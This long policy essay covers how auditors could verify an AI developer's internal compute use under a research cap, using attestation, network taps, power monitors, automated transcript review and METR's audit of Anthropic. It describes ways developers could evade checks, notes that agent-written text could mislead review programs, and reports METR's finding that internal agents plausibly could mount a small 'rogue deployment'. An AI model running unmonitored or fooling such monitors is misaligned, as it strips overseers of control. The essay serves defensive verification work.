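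Outsiders can inspect a published design, but they can't tell from it whether the factory followed it, and the GPU around the open component remains proprietary. Open designs would therefore help most against accidental flaws, which account for many of the known attacks. They would also make it harder for a vendor to hide a backdoor from its customers, but they would offer little protection against a state that controls the factory.

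### When each side relies only on its own devices

*A system overview* recommends that two rival states each bring a computer they trust, instead of seeking general-purpose chips that both could trust. When the verifier's device computes a result from the developer's confidential data, the developer's device repeats the calculation, and nothing leaves the room until the two results match. A sabotaged chip on one side can then cause a mismatch, but it can't make the other side's chip accept a false result.

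Both sides still have to trust the parts that control where data goes, but these can be very simple. An optical splitter, for instance, is essentially two glass fibres fused together so that light in one also enters the other. It contains no logic that anyone could secretly reprogram, and either side can remove one without warning and test it in a laboratory.

The verifier wouldn't need to trust the developer's GPUs, because it would re-run samples of the tapped traffic on equipment it trusts. This avoids the problems of stolen vendor keys and sabotaged AI chips. Security would then depend on the wiring, because an extra cable that bypasses a tap would defeat the system. This is a good tradeoff, because inspectors can find a cable much more easily than a flaw among billions of transistors.

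Under this arrangement, a device can deliberately give a wrong answer, and each fault it causes could pass one bit of secret information to its owner. The two sides therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. A domestic regulator probably wouldn't need all of this, because it could run the same checks on ordinary computers bought from a supplier that the developer doesn't control.

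### Whether cheating pays

None of these protections makes tampering impossible. The case for using them anyway rests on deterrence. If *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the loss from being caught and *G* the expected gain, cheating does not pay when

*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a secret research programme would be worth $1 billion to a developer. If the chance of detection is 10%, the loss from being caught has to exceed $10 billion to deter it. Repeated checks lower this threshold because the developer has to evade every one. A 3% chance of detection each week becomes a 79% chance over a year, so the loss has to exceed only about $1.3 billion.

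Detection must also lead to a penalty, and false alarms do the most damage at this step because they let a developer blame a failed check on a software bug or a broken chip. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to prefer firmware flaws that offer this excuse. If investigators could prove intent in only one case in five, the 79% would fall to about 16%, and the necessary loss would rise above $6 billion.

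The more honest faults a data centre has, the more cheating can go unnoticed among them. If it normally has 100 failed checks a week, the total will often vary by 10 through chance, and five more caused by cheating won't stand out. But if it normally has four, five more would soon look suspicious. Making hardware and software more predictable therefore strengthens deterrence even if it catches no additional cheats. A regulator could also charge the developer for every unexplained failure above an agreed limit, whatever the cause. This would remove most of the benefit of a good excuse and give honest developers a reason to fix their faults.

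The same reasoning applies to missing equipment. If the rules accept that 0.1% of a 100,000-chip fleet may be lost or broken, a developer could report 100 working chips as lost or broken and keep using them. By the earlier estimate, those chips could process nearly a billion tokens a day. The auditor should ask to inspect any chips the developer reports as broken.

Deterrence also works only if the gain from tampering is limited. A developer convinced that it is a few months from a permanent lead over its rivals may consider secret research worth any fine, and a government that depends on the developer may hesitate to impose a severe one. Personal criminal liability for executives might help, since they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as they can a fine.

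Petrie and Aarne argue that a system need only make cheating unattractive to most actors in most circumstances, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made secret violations less attractive. It is a poor example because the Soviet Union ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention, which had no system of routine inspections. A better lesson is that a small chance of detection does not deter a state that badly wants what the treaty forbids.

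### What is enough for each adversary

Existing attestation and signed firmware are probably enough against a company that misreports its figures slightly by exploiting ambiguous definitions, if an auditor also checks how it classifies jobs. To misreport more than that, the company would need someone to open a server and steal a key, which nobody could later defend as an honest disagreement over definitions.

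Today's TEEs are not enough by themselves against a company prepared to deceive its regulator. They also need seals applied before delivery, unannounced inspections, and preferably guards the company doesn't employ. Whistleblower protection matters at least as much, because most sizable schemes need people to carry them out. They may need fewer people as AI agents take over more of a developer's technical work. An agent could look for a firmware flaw without many employees knowing, although somebody would still have to handle the hardware. With all these measures in place, a regulator could reasonably expect to catch tampering that affected thousands of GPUs. It could not rule out tampering with a few servers, so verifying that nobody used a new model before a set date would still depend heavily on whistleblowers.

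A state that protects its developers can compromise vendor keys, factories and perhaps the domestic regulator. A foreign verifier would need its own devices, guards the state doesn't command, and access at short notice. Ansari suggests the standard nuclear inspectors use, which is that tampering should leave evidence someone can later find. That standard is achievable for violations involving large clusters. No seal or signing key would help with a few racks in a military building that inspectors aren't allowed to enter.

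## Privacy, trade secrets and the cost of being checked

Seals, guards and surprise inspections bring outsiders close to machines that hold confidential information. An honest developer may refuse a check to protect that information, and a dishonest one can use the same concern as an excuse. How much a check exposes depends on whose information it involves and how closely the verifier looks.

### Whose secrets are at stake

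Customers send AI models their source code, medical records and legal documents. These customers have no part in a dispute about a developer's internal use, but an auditor still needs evidence about their traffic, because the developer could disguise its own research as customer traffic. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries faces greater privacy obstacles than monitoring training runs.

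Logs can also identify employees. Dean and Larsen's example log includes the name of a research job's owner. Employers can usually already see what staff do on company systems, but a complete and permanent record would be easier to search. A company could use it to find out who asked an internal model how to report a violation. Since the claims that are hardest to verify depend on whistleblowers, staff would need a way to reach the auditor outside the company's systems.

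The developer wants to protect both its weights and its research methods. A verifier that could extract only a few kilobytes would not threaten the weights, but it could still take some of the developer's best ideas.

Military and intelligence agencies have secrets that the developer can't agree to reveal on their behalf. Their prompts may be classified, and even a sudden rise in their traffic could warn an adversary of an operation. Suppose an agency uses 2,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips and nobody may inspect them. The share claim in the first section has a margin of just under 2.5 percentage points, and those chips alone would use up 2 of them. The auditor could still attach a power monitor or limit the chips' bandwidth without exposing any prompts, which would make a large training run difficult to hide. But neither measure would show whether the developer's own researchers were also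 using the chips.

### What each kind of evidence gives away

| Evidence | What it reveals in normal use | What a hostile verifier might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation reports | The chip's identity, firmware and software | Which machines have unpatched flaws, and how often the developer changes its models |
| Usage counters | How much work each chip did | The size of a model or a training run; at fine resolution, secret data |
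| Power traces | Whether a chip is training or serving | When a major run starts, stalls or ends; at fine resolution, possibly encryption keys |
| Hashes | That a record existed at a certain time | Short texts, by guessing, and whether two records are identical |
| Transcripts | Everything in the conversation | Research plans, customers' secrets and who is working on what |
| Location signals | A chip's approximate position | The size of each site, movements of hardware and targets for sabotage |

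Even a plain total can reveal a developer's secrets. In the earlier metering example, a model needed about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to process a billion tokens. An auditor who received both numbers could infer that the model uses about 100 billion parameters per token, a figure developers often keep secret. To prevent this, the developer could report one total for all its models, or both sides could compare the numbers inside a sealed facility.

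Frequent readings expose much more. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attacks, in which performance counters revealed secrets from workloads inside a TEE. These attacks work because the operations a program performs can depend on its data. A simple encryption program might do an extra multiplication only when a bit of the key is 1. Someone who reads the counter after each step can work out the key, even though the memory holding it stays encrypted.

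An auditor needs far less detail than that. A chip could sign hourly totals, each combining a vast number of steps, without releasing the detailed readings. As with other side-channel attacks, the developer is best placed to take detailed readings, so the secrets most at risk are those of its customers and the auditor.

The same remedy works for power readings. Kimpson's monitor needed only 25 numbers from each five-second window, so a sealed version could discard the raw readings, keep those numbers inside and send out only its alarms. Inspectors would still need more detail while making their reference recordings, but the developer could run the recorded jobs on non-sensitive data.

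A verifier can recover a short text from its hash by guessing. Cankaya and colleagues consider the worst case for their network tap, in which each packet carries a single token of the response and the tap hashes every packet separately. A model typically has about 200,000 possible tokens. If the rest of the packet is predictable, the verifier can hash all 200,000 versions in advance and read every response by looking up each packet's hash.

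Text quickly becomes harder to guess as it gets longer. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a specialised chip can compute 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, the speed of a Bitcoin-mining machine. If 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence, that is enough to guess almost seven tokens in a row. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing 100 packets together. A developer could add random padding instead, but padding is easy to hide a message in, so larger groups seem better.

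Grouping doesn't hide the timing or volume of traffic. Gloria Z warns that someone who knows when a request was sent may be able to match it to activity on a machine and identify the user.

### Checks that nobody has to read

The verifier holds only hashes of most records, but a person or a program has to examine the sampled ones. Even if this happens in a sealed facility inside the developer's building, the verifier's program could be designed to leak secrets, so the developer will want to read it first. But if the developer also reads the test questions, it can prepare for them. One solution is to let both sides read the program, load the questions separately as encrypted data, and fix in advance what the program may output.

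The smallest useful output is a yes or a no. Baker and colleagues point out that even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or some of the training data. Yes-or-no answers can also leak information, but slowly. An audit of 3,200 records a week produces 3,200 answers, which can carry at most 400 bytes. At that rate, the ten-kilobyte code change from the earlier section on network taps would take 25 weeks to extract.

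Extracting that much would require tests designed to fail about half the records. In an honest audit where 999 records in 1,000 pass, a week's answers carry only about 37 bits of information. A developer worried about spying should look closely at any test whose results are evenly split.

A verifier can't tell from a bare "no" what went wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then sample the suspicious area more heavily, and then let the tests output more detail. After that, people may look at the records directly, starting with the developer's own staff, and if necessary the verifier may read the developer's code. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that some clusters shut down during the investigation. Every false alarm can therefore expose some of an honest developer's secrets, which gives the developer a strong reason to make its software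 repeatable.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently built automated review systems for customers who don't want the companies' staff to see their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for signs of misuse across a customer's related requests. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys and the software sends its alerts to the customers. Anthropic says that checking each conversation separately and then deleting it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts.

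An auditor could apply the same approach to internal AI use. A program would read all the transcripts from a developer's coding agents, sort the work into testing, safety research and capabilities research, and release only the total for each category. This would provide much of the information that physical signals can't, without showing any conversations to outsiders.

The last step, human review, would have to change, though. Anthropic still considers a human reviewer valuable for confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms, and its system leaves that job to the customer's own staff, who often have the necessary clearance. In an audit of internal use, the people with clearance work for the developer being audited, so the two sides would need to agree on independent reviewers, probably with strict limits on whom they could work for afterwards. They would also have to test whether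 text in a transcript could mislead the program, since research agents write much of that text.

### Customers whose data nobody may keep

Some business customers have *zero data retention* (ZDR), meaning the AI company deletes their prompts and the model's responses after processing each request. The log that Dean and Larsen propose therefore has no transcripts for these customers, or for any monitoring program that checks their traffic.

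A developer could use this to hide internal research. It could set up an account that appears to belong to a ZDR customer, run its own research agents through it, and tell the auditor that the contract forbids keeping the text. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, serving customers takes 19% of the compute. If a third of that were ZDR traffic, the auditor would have no transcripts for about 6% of the fleet's compute, more than twice the margin in the share claim.

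Developers have been changing these arrangements for their own safety reasons. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days by default. Eligible customers can use ZDR with the Fable models for their own internal applications until the new safeguards are ready. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this policy with OpenAI's plan to serve its most advanced models without retaining business customers' data. But OpenAI requires customers who combine ZDR with Private Safety Processing to set up storage that they control, so the text is still kept.

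Customer-held logs could greatly help an auditor. Baker and colleagues suggest letting customers keep their own records and submit them when asked. The auditor would pick a hash from a network tap, and the customer would send the matching text to the sealed facility without the developer keeping a copy. Neither company has offered its system for this purpose, and a bank that worked hard to keep its data from an AI company may not want to send it to an auditor.

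A lighter check would ask the customer only to confirm how many tokens it bought that month. This would expose no text and would catch an invented customer, or a real one whose usage the developer had inflated. It would not catch a customer that colluded with the developer. Baker and colleagues also propose trusting very small customers, because a large violation would need too many of them to conspire. The auditor would still have to check the identities of a random few, because a developer could easily create thousands of fake accounts. Baker and colleagues add that a small customer might not notice if the developer used a somewhat smaller model than promised, so its confirmation would be weak evidence of how much computing the job took.

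A promise to delete data also needs checking. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a test in which Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing bait. The test exposed three providers that intruders had breached, and someone tried stolen keys to Amazon's cloud within hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials and so benefits from the warning. *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the software company Vercel will label a provider's claim of zero data retention (ZDR) as audited only after an independent security firm has examined the provider's code and infrastructure, tested how it handles live traffic, and published the findings. Three providers have started these audits.

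These breaches are also a reason to keep audit records only briefly, since every stored transcript could be stolen. Keeping them for thirty days would be enough for weekly sampling, but it would rule out checking today's hashes with better proofs in a few years. A sensible compromise would be to keep customers' records for weeks and the developer's internal records for years. The internal records matter more to the audit, and no customer's contract prevents the developer from keeping most of them.

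### The bill

Storage is surprisingly cheap. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the cost for 100,000 GPUs that each send out 2,000 tokens a second, with every token in its own 200-byte package. They put a year of this traffic at 1,260 petabytes and the drives to hold it at about €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The table extends their calculation at the same price per drive:

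| What someone has to store | Volume | Drives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's outgoing traffic for a year | 1,260 petabytes | €22.5 million |
| The developer's outgoing traffic for 30 days | 104 petabytes | €1.9 million |
| The verifier's hashes for a year, one per packet | 200 petabytes | €3.6 million |
| The verifier's hashes for a year, one per 100 packets | 2 petabytes | €36,000 |

Hashing 100 packets at a time therefore saves the verifier money and prevents it from guessing the text. But the developer must reproduce all 100 packets for the verifier to check one.

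Baker and colleagues estimate a much lower figure, around 0.01% of the cost of running the model. They assume a month of storage instead of a year and count only the text, without the packaging. Storing the text from internal agents could cost more than either estimate suggests. If an agent reads 100 tokens for each one it writes, at four bytes per token, the incoming text adds 400 bytes to the 200 stored for each output token. This triples the storage, though it would still be a small part of the budget.

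The taps need little computing power. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash all the outgoing traffic from those 100,000 GPUs using around an eighth of its capacity. The delay is also modest. The tap may hold packets for up to 10 milliseconds, which would go unnoticed in a chat. An agent that makes 1,000 consecutive calls to a model might finish 20 seconds later if the tap held traffic in both directions.

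Lost performance is by far the largest burden. Yin and Wang measured a loss of 13–27%. Even if better scheduling reduced that to 10%, running 100,000 GPUs in confidential mode would be like switching off 10,000 of them. A developer would have good reason to resist that for its whole fleet, but might accept it on the clusters that run internal agents, where the auditor most needs to know what software is running.

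### A new way in for spies

Monitoring hardware could itself become a target. An intruder who took control of FlexHEG's guarantee processors could copy the weights and every prompt. In a similar case in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly activated the wiretapping functions meant for lawful police intercepts in Vodafone Greece's network and listened to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

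Suspicion about a chip can hurt its maker commercially even when no flaw has been publicly shown. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, but within two weeks Chinese authorities were reportedly urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

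Nvidia couldn't easily prove that the chip was safe, because buyers can't inspect it thoroughly enough to rule out a hidden function. This is a reason to keep monitoring equipment separate from the chip and simple enough for both sides to examine. With Cankaya and colleagues' tap, the developer gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier, and the developer's own device controls when it is sent, so the verifier's equipment can't hide a signal in the timing. A spy would get very little from the tap but could still attack the developer's archive or the sealed facility.

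Devices that can disable a chip add a further risk. A signed counter only reports on a chip, but the licence-checking blocks described earlier for metering can turn it off. Whoever held or stole the signing key could threaten to shut down a company's entire fleet. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For verifying internal use, it would be safer to start with devices that can't disable chips, even though this gives up the licences' ability to limit chips the auditor doesn't know about.

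### Surveillance by the state, and of the state

A government might also use the system against its own citizens. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, sees a revival of the long debate over whether companies must provide encryption backdoors, which let governments read encrypted data. Lu examines monitoring under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches, and the First, which protects speech. The constitutional concerns arise when monitoring requires access to encrypted user data or forces a company to build the ability to decrypt it.

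Power monitors, signed totals and chip inventories require neither, but automated review of transcripts comes much closer. A program that sorts every conversation into research or customer service could, with a change to its instructions, sort them by political opinion, and the users might never find out. Attestation could reveal such a change to an outside auditor if the measurement includes the instructions. Limiting automated review to the developer's internal accounts would remove most of the danger, and the auditor can still check customers' accounts through billing records and confirmed totals.

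Gloria Z counts the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst possible failures, but argues that auditing doesn't have to cause it. An auditor can verify, without seeing the data, that the right software handles it. She adds that the same method could be used to check whether a government is misusing AI for surveillance. A police force, for instance, might have to run its AI system in a TEE, with software that blocks searches for anyone not named in a warrant and records every search in a log that nobody can edit. A court or a parliamentary committee could then request attestation reports and compare the log with the warrants.

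This is a good reply to the claim that verification tools can only strengthen the state, but it is weaker as a prediction, because governments write the rules and often exempt their security agencies from them. An agency, like a company, could also run a second system that never attests to anything, and it would control the building, the staff and perhaps the auditor's clearance. Exempting those agencies would weaken the checks on developers too, because a company could move some of its own research onto chips reserved for a classified contract, where auditors could not inspect it.

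## How ready the mechanisms are, and what audits can do without them

Auditors could use only some of the mechanisms described so far, because others are still laboratory prototypes or designs. Without them, auditors can still read code, interview staff and go through records. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders an unusually good opportunity to try these methods.

### What an auditor could buy today

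In April 2026 Ansari rated each of 20 hardware mechanisms as deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring R&D, or speculative. Ansari rated cloud billing records as deployable, workload classification as deployable only where users cooperate, and on-chip metering as requiring R&D. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including metering, cryptographic proof of training and controls built into chips, were the least mature.

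Later prototypes have changed parts of this assessment. Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since published some and tested classifiers against disguised jobs, though only on small test systems and in simulations. FlashProve has shown that a developer can prove which model produced a reply, and Nvidia plans to require some customers to use location software. The on-chip meters are still only designs.

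| Mechanism | Stage in December 2026 | What it lacks for checking internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs and cloud bills | In use | Evidence that the logs are true |
| Attestation of servers and racks | Sold today | Resistance to physical attack, and coverage of every chip |
| Location software | In use | Precision, and a record against owners who cheat |
| Power monitors on single chips | Demonstrated in a laboratory | A trial in a working data centre |
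| Proofs of inference | Demonstrated in a laboratory | Support for requests longer than 1,024 tokens |
| Workload certificates | Limited version demonstrated | A way to check what the developer declares |
| Network taps with re-execution | Designed on paper | A test of the whole system on real equipment |
| Signed counters and licence-checking blocks | Designed on paper | New chips |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Designed on paper | New hardware that can keep up with the chip |
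| Proof of an entire frontier training run | Speculative | A method that works at that scale |

The most mature mechanisms aren't necessarily the most useful. Companies have sold attestation for years, yet researchers can forge its reports with equipment costing under $1,000.

### New chips and add-on devices

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that wide deployment would take about 4 more years. If the firms began in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

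Chips have enough room for licence-checking hardware. One design uses 10,000 licence-checking blocks of at most 40,000 transistors each, which together would make up at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

The four-year estimate for deployment may be too pessimistic for a frontier developer, because its fleet changes faster than the world's. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025, so chips added that year made up about 78% of its computing power by December. If another developer grew that fast after the new chips went on sale, they could supply most of its computing power within a year, though the older chips supplying the other 22% would still need another kind of check.

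Advocates of retrofitted devices, which attach to the cables or power supplies of existing machines, say they could be ready in months. That is plausible for a first working unit, since a network tap needs only optical splitters and a programmable chip, which are already on sale. Two years seems a more realistic target for a whole fleet, because testers would first have to attack the device and fix its weaknesses, and technicians would then have to install thousands of units without interrupting the developer's work.

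Ansari suggests both adapting the counters in existing chips for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, and developing guarantee processors for uses that need more assurance. The adapted counters suit rented chips better than chips a developer owns, because an owner who controls the machine can reset them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, used no special hardware and is the best available test of what auditors can learn through access alone. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly to analyse data.

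*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR better access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models. The records included the date each model became available to most employees. An auditor would need this date to check whether a company had followed a rule against early internal use, and a power meter can't supply it. But METR got the date from Anthropic, so it was still relying on the company's records.

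METR's main benchmark measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team agreed on the overall estimate of about twice the earlier pace, but a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early "signs of life".

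Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, which no device on a chip could have done. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

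The interviews were better for explaining the speed-up than for measuring it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In informal polls, staff estimated that the strongest internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

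Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but not what had been redacted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since helping rivals speed up would defeat the purpose of pacing AI, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, because METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

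For a cap on research compute, the most important detail is that METR did not reach a conclusion about how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that the company called off this check midway. In September Anthropic had said that embedded evaluators would monitor measurements of this kind, and they may still do so. But as the episode shows, the company can withdraw a question, which is the main weakness of voluntary access.

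METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that an inspector with a legal right of entry would not face.

### Evaluators, reviewers and whistleblowers

Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access while METR was still working on this assessment. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR and said the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for independence include that an evaluator holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that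 six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce restrictions on AI research, including much of what such evaluators could do. Scher wrote the list with an international halt in mind. Only five directly concern what declared chips are doing. Twelve apply to organisations known to do risky research, eight to secret projects, and three to stopping the spread of dangerous models, algorithms and data.

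For known organisations, Scher gives the highest priority to AI code review. A program would screen all the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. Inspectors would need to know that the right review ran every time and that nobody could trick the reviewing model. Attestation could help with the first requirement by showing which program ran. The second requires people to keep attacking the reviewer with misleading code.

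Full-time auditors could judge the purpose of a computing job, which can't be determined from the chips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor at an AI developer could attend planning meetings and ask why a job described as product work needs a new training method. However, a few auditors can't follow thousands of staff and agents, so they would depend on logs to choose where to look.

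Interviews and signed statements make a lie harder to organise. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that the organisation is doing no restricted research. At a capped developer, employees could instead sign the figures for their own divisions. A false total would then require several people to lie, or to sign something they had not checked.

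Whistleblowers are especially useful for catching small violations. If a team starts using a new model early on 50 chips, a colleague might know about it, even if random sampling would take weeks to find it. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At that rate, an employee could receive $100–300 million from a $1 billion fine. But a reward helps only if someone notices the violation and knows it breaks a rule, and fewer people may notice as agents take over more of the work. However, agents leave logs, and Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

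Penalties would also discourage violations directly. Scher informally estimates that making frontier research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. That guess doesn't apply to a cap, because employees would still be doing legal work and might not know when the company's total had exceeded the limit. Under a cap, the penalty should fall on the executives who sign the total.

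Auditors can also test whether monitoring works. Bot Mutiny mentions a three-week exercise inside OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production systems, but METR has not verified this. Attestation might have confirmed that the monitoring software was running, but would not have revealed the vulnerabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier exercise that year with broader access, covering the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

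### Research that fits on eight chips

Some research needs so little compute that chip meters and power monitors probably wouldn't reveal it. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations in total. At 40% of their peak speed, eight H100s would perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

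These small clusters are easier to find inside a known company, but a cap would still leave room for many of them. The share claim could leave 2,500 chips unexplained, enough for about 300 such clusters at once.

A cap could still slow the research considerably, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. Scher also cites evidence that the benefits of several of the most important innovations differ between small and large scales. A developer would therefore need large experiments to find out which ideas were worth using, and a meter can count those. How much this would slow a frontier developer is uncertain, because nobody has publicly established how far compute limits its research. Agents may also get better at predicting which small-scale results will hold up at larger scales.

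Code review and interviews can uncover small experiments that meters miss. Scher thinks there are probably tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier AI, which is few enough to monitor under an agreement. That advantage would shrink if copies of an AI model did most of the research, especially if the model could run on ordinary consumer hardware.

### Who could require the evidence

Regulators could start with records that already exist. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical check. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively feasible, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to cheat. A new law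 could require hashed logs, chip inventories and access for auditors without waiting for new hardware. The Chip Security Act would not do this, because it concerns exported chips.

Amodei's proposed legislation would cover risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as limits on the pace of development. Verification would benefit most if the law gave evaluators a right to the access that developers now grant voluntarily, and let the regulator decide what developers may redact.

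Contracts could work sooner in some places. A cloud company could make attestation a condition of renting its newest chips, or a government could require it from AI companies that want to sell to it. Ansari also discusses rules that would make cloud companies identify who ultimately owns or controls a large customer. Such rules would help an auditor find chips that a developer had rented through a subsidiary. But a cloud company that earns billions from a developer has little reason to impose unwelcome terms on it unless other cloud companies do the same.

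Developers could also make agreements with each other. They have equally strong interests in checking their rivals and keeping their own methods secret, so they would need an auditor they all accepted. As a first step, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a pledge to work with an auditor doesn't establish what the auditor may see. Competition authorities might also object if rivals agreed to limit their research.

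A treaty could give inspectors stronger rights, but these only help if countries are willing to request inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. An AI treaty would work better if inspections were frequent and routine, so that asking for one didn't amount to an accusation.

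So far, developers have mostly offered people access, along with figures the developers compile themselves. Anthropic has gone further than most, but it still treats compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish. An auditor could examine this information privately and publish only whether the developer stayed under its cap.

### A research cap after three months, two years and five years

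Suppose a regulator imposes the 40% cap from the first section on the same developer, which has 100,000 chips and declares 37.5% of its compute as capabilities research. Another 7% of its compute is idle, and 6% serves customers whose text the company may not keep. The remaining 49.5% goes to other work, such as ordinary customer service and safety research. The amounts in the table are invented, but they show how better evidence might shrink the unexplained share:

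| Compute that might really be research (% of the fleet) | After three months | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | 7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Customers whose text nobody keeps | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Other work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total unexplained | 9.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Declared research plus the unexplained total | 47 | 39.5 | 38.5 |

In the first three months, the auditor has only people and existing records. The developer hashes its job log every night, and the auditor compares the log with cloud bills and the chip inventory with manufacturers' sales records. The auditor also samples 300 jobs from the other work, in proportion to their chip-hours, and reads their code. A sample of this size has a 95% chance of exposing mislabelling if it affects 1% of this work, which is about half a percent of the fleet. Customers who account for two-thirds of the traffic that has no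 stored text confirm their bills.

The auditor still can't rule out a violation, mainly because of the idle chips. The developer could switch off as many of them as possible while the auditor watches and seals the power connections. This would take days and need no new technology. Otherwise, the developer would have to declare less than 30.5% to show that it complied. Even then, the auditor would be trusting that the log matches the jobs that actually ran. A carefully forged log might pass unless an employee reported it.

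After two years, power monitors could confirm that most of the chips reported as idle were idle. Network taps could cover the clusters that serve customers and run internal agents, and a sealed facility could re-run a few thousand sampled requests a week. The auditor would then test the log against evidence that the developer didn't write. The developer would pass by half a percentage point if the laboratory results held up in a real data centre and the taps worked as designed.

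After five years, new chips might sign their own usage counters. If development began in January 2027, the first of these chips could arrive between mid-2028 and early 2031, so by the end of 2031 they might make up most of the fleet or only the latest purchases. Signed counters would make unlogged work much harder to hide. They would not reduce the half a percent for mislabelled work, because finding mislabelled work depends on people or programs reading code. The auditor could reduce that figure at any stage by reading the code from more jobs.

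Five years may be too long to wait. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that the company's research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. These extrapolations can easily be wrong by years. But if they are roughly right, enforcement of a cap would have to rely on the evidence available in its first few months. The most useful steps in 2027 would then be to give auditors a right of entry, make developers hash their logs, and switch off the idle racks.
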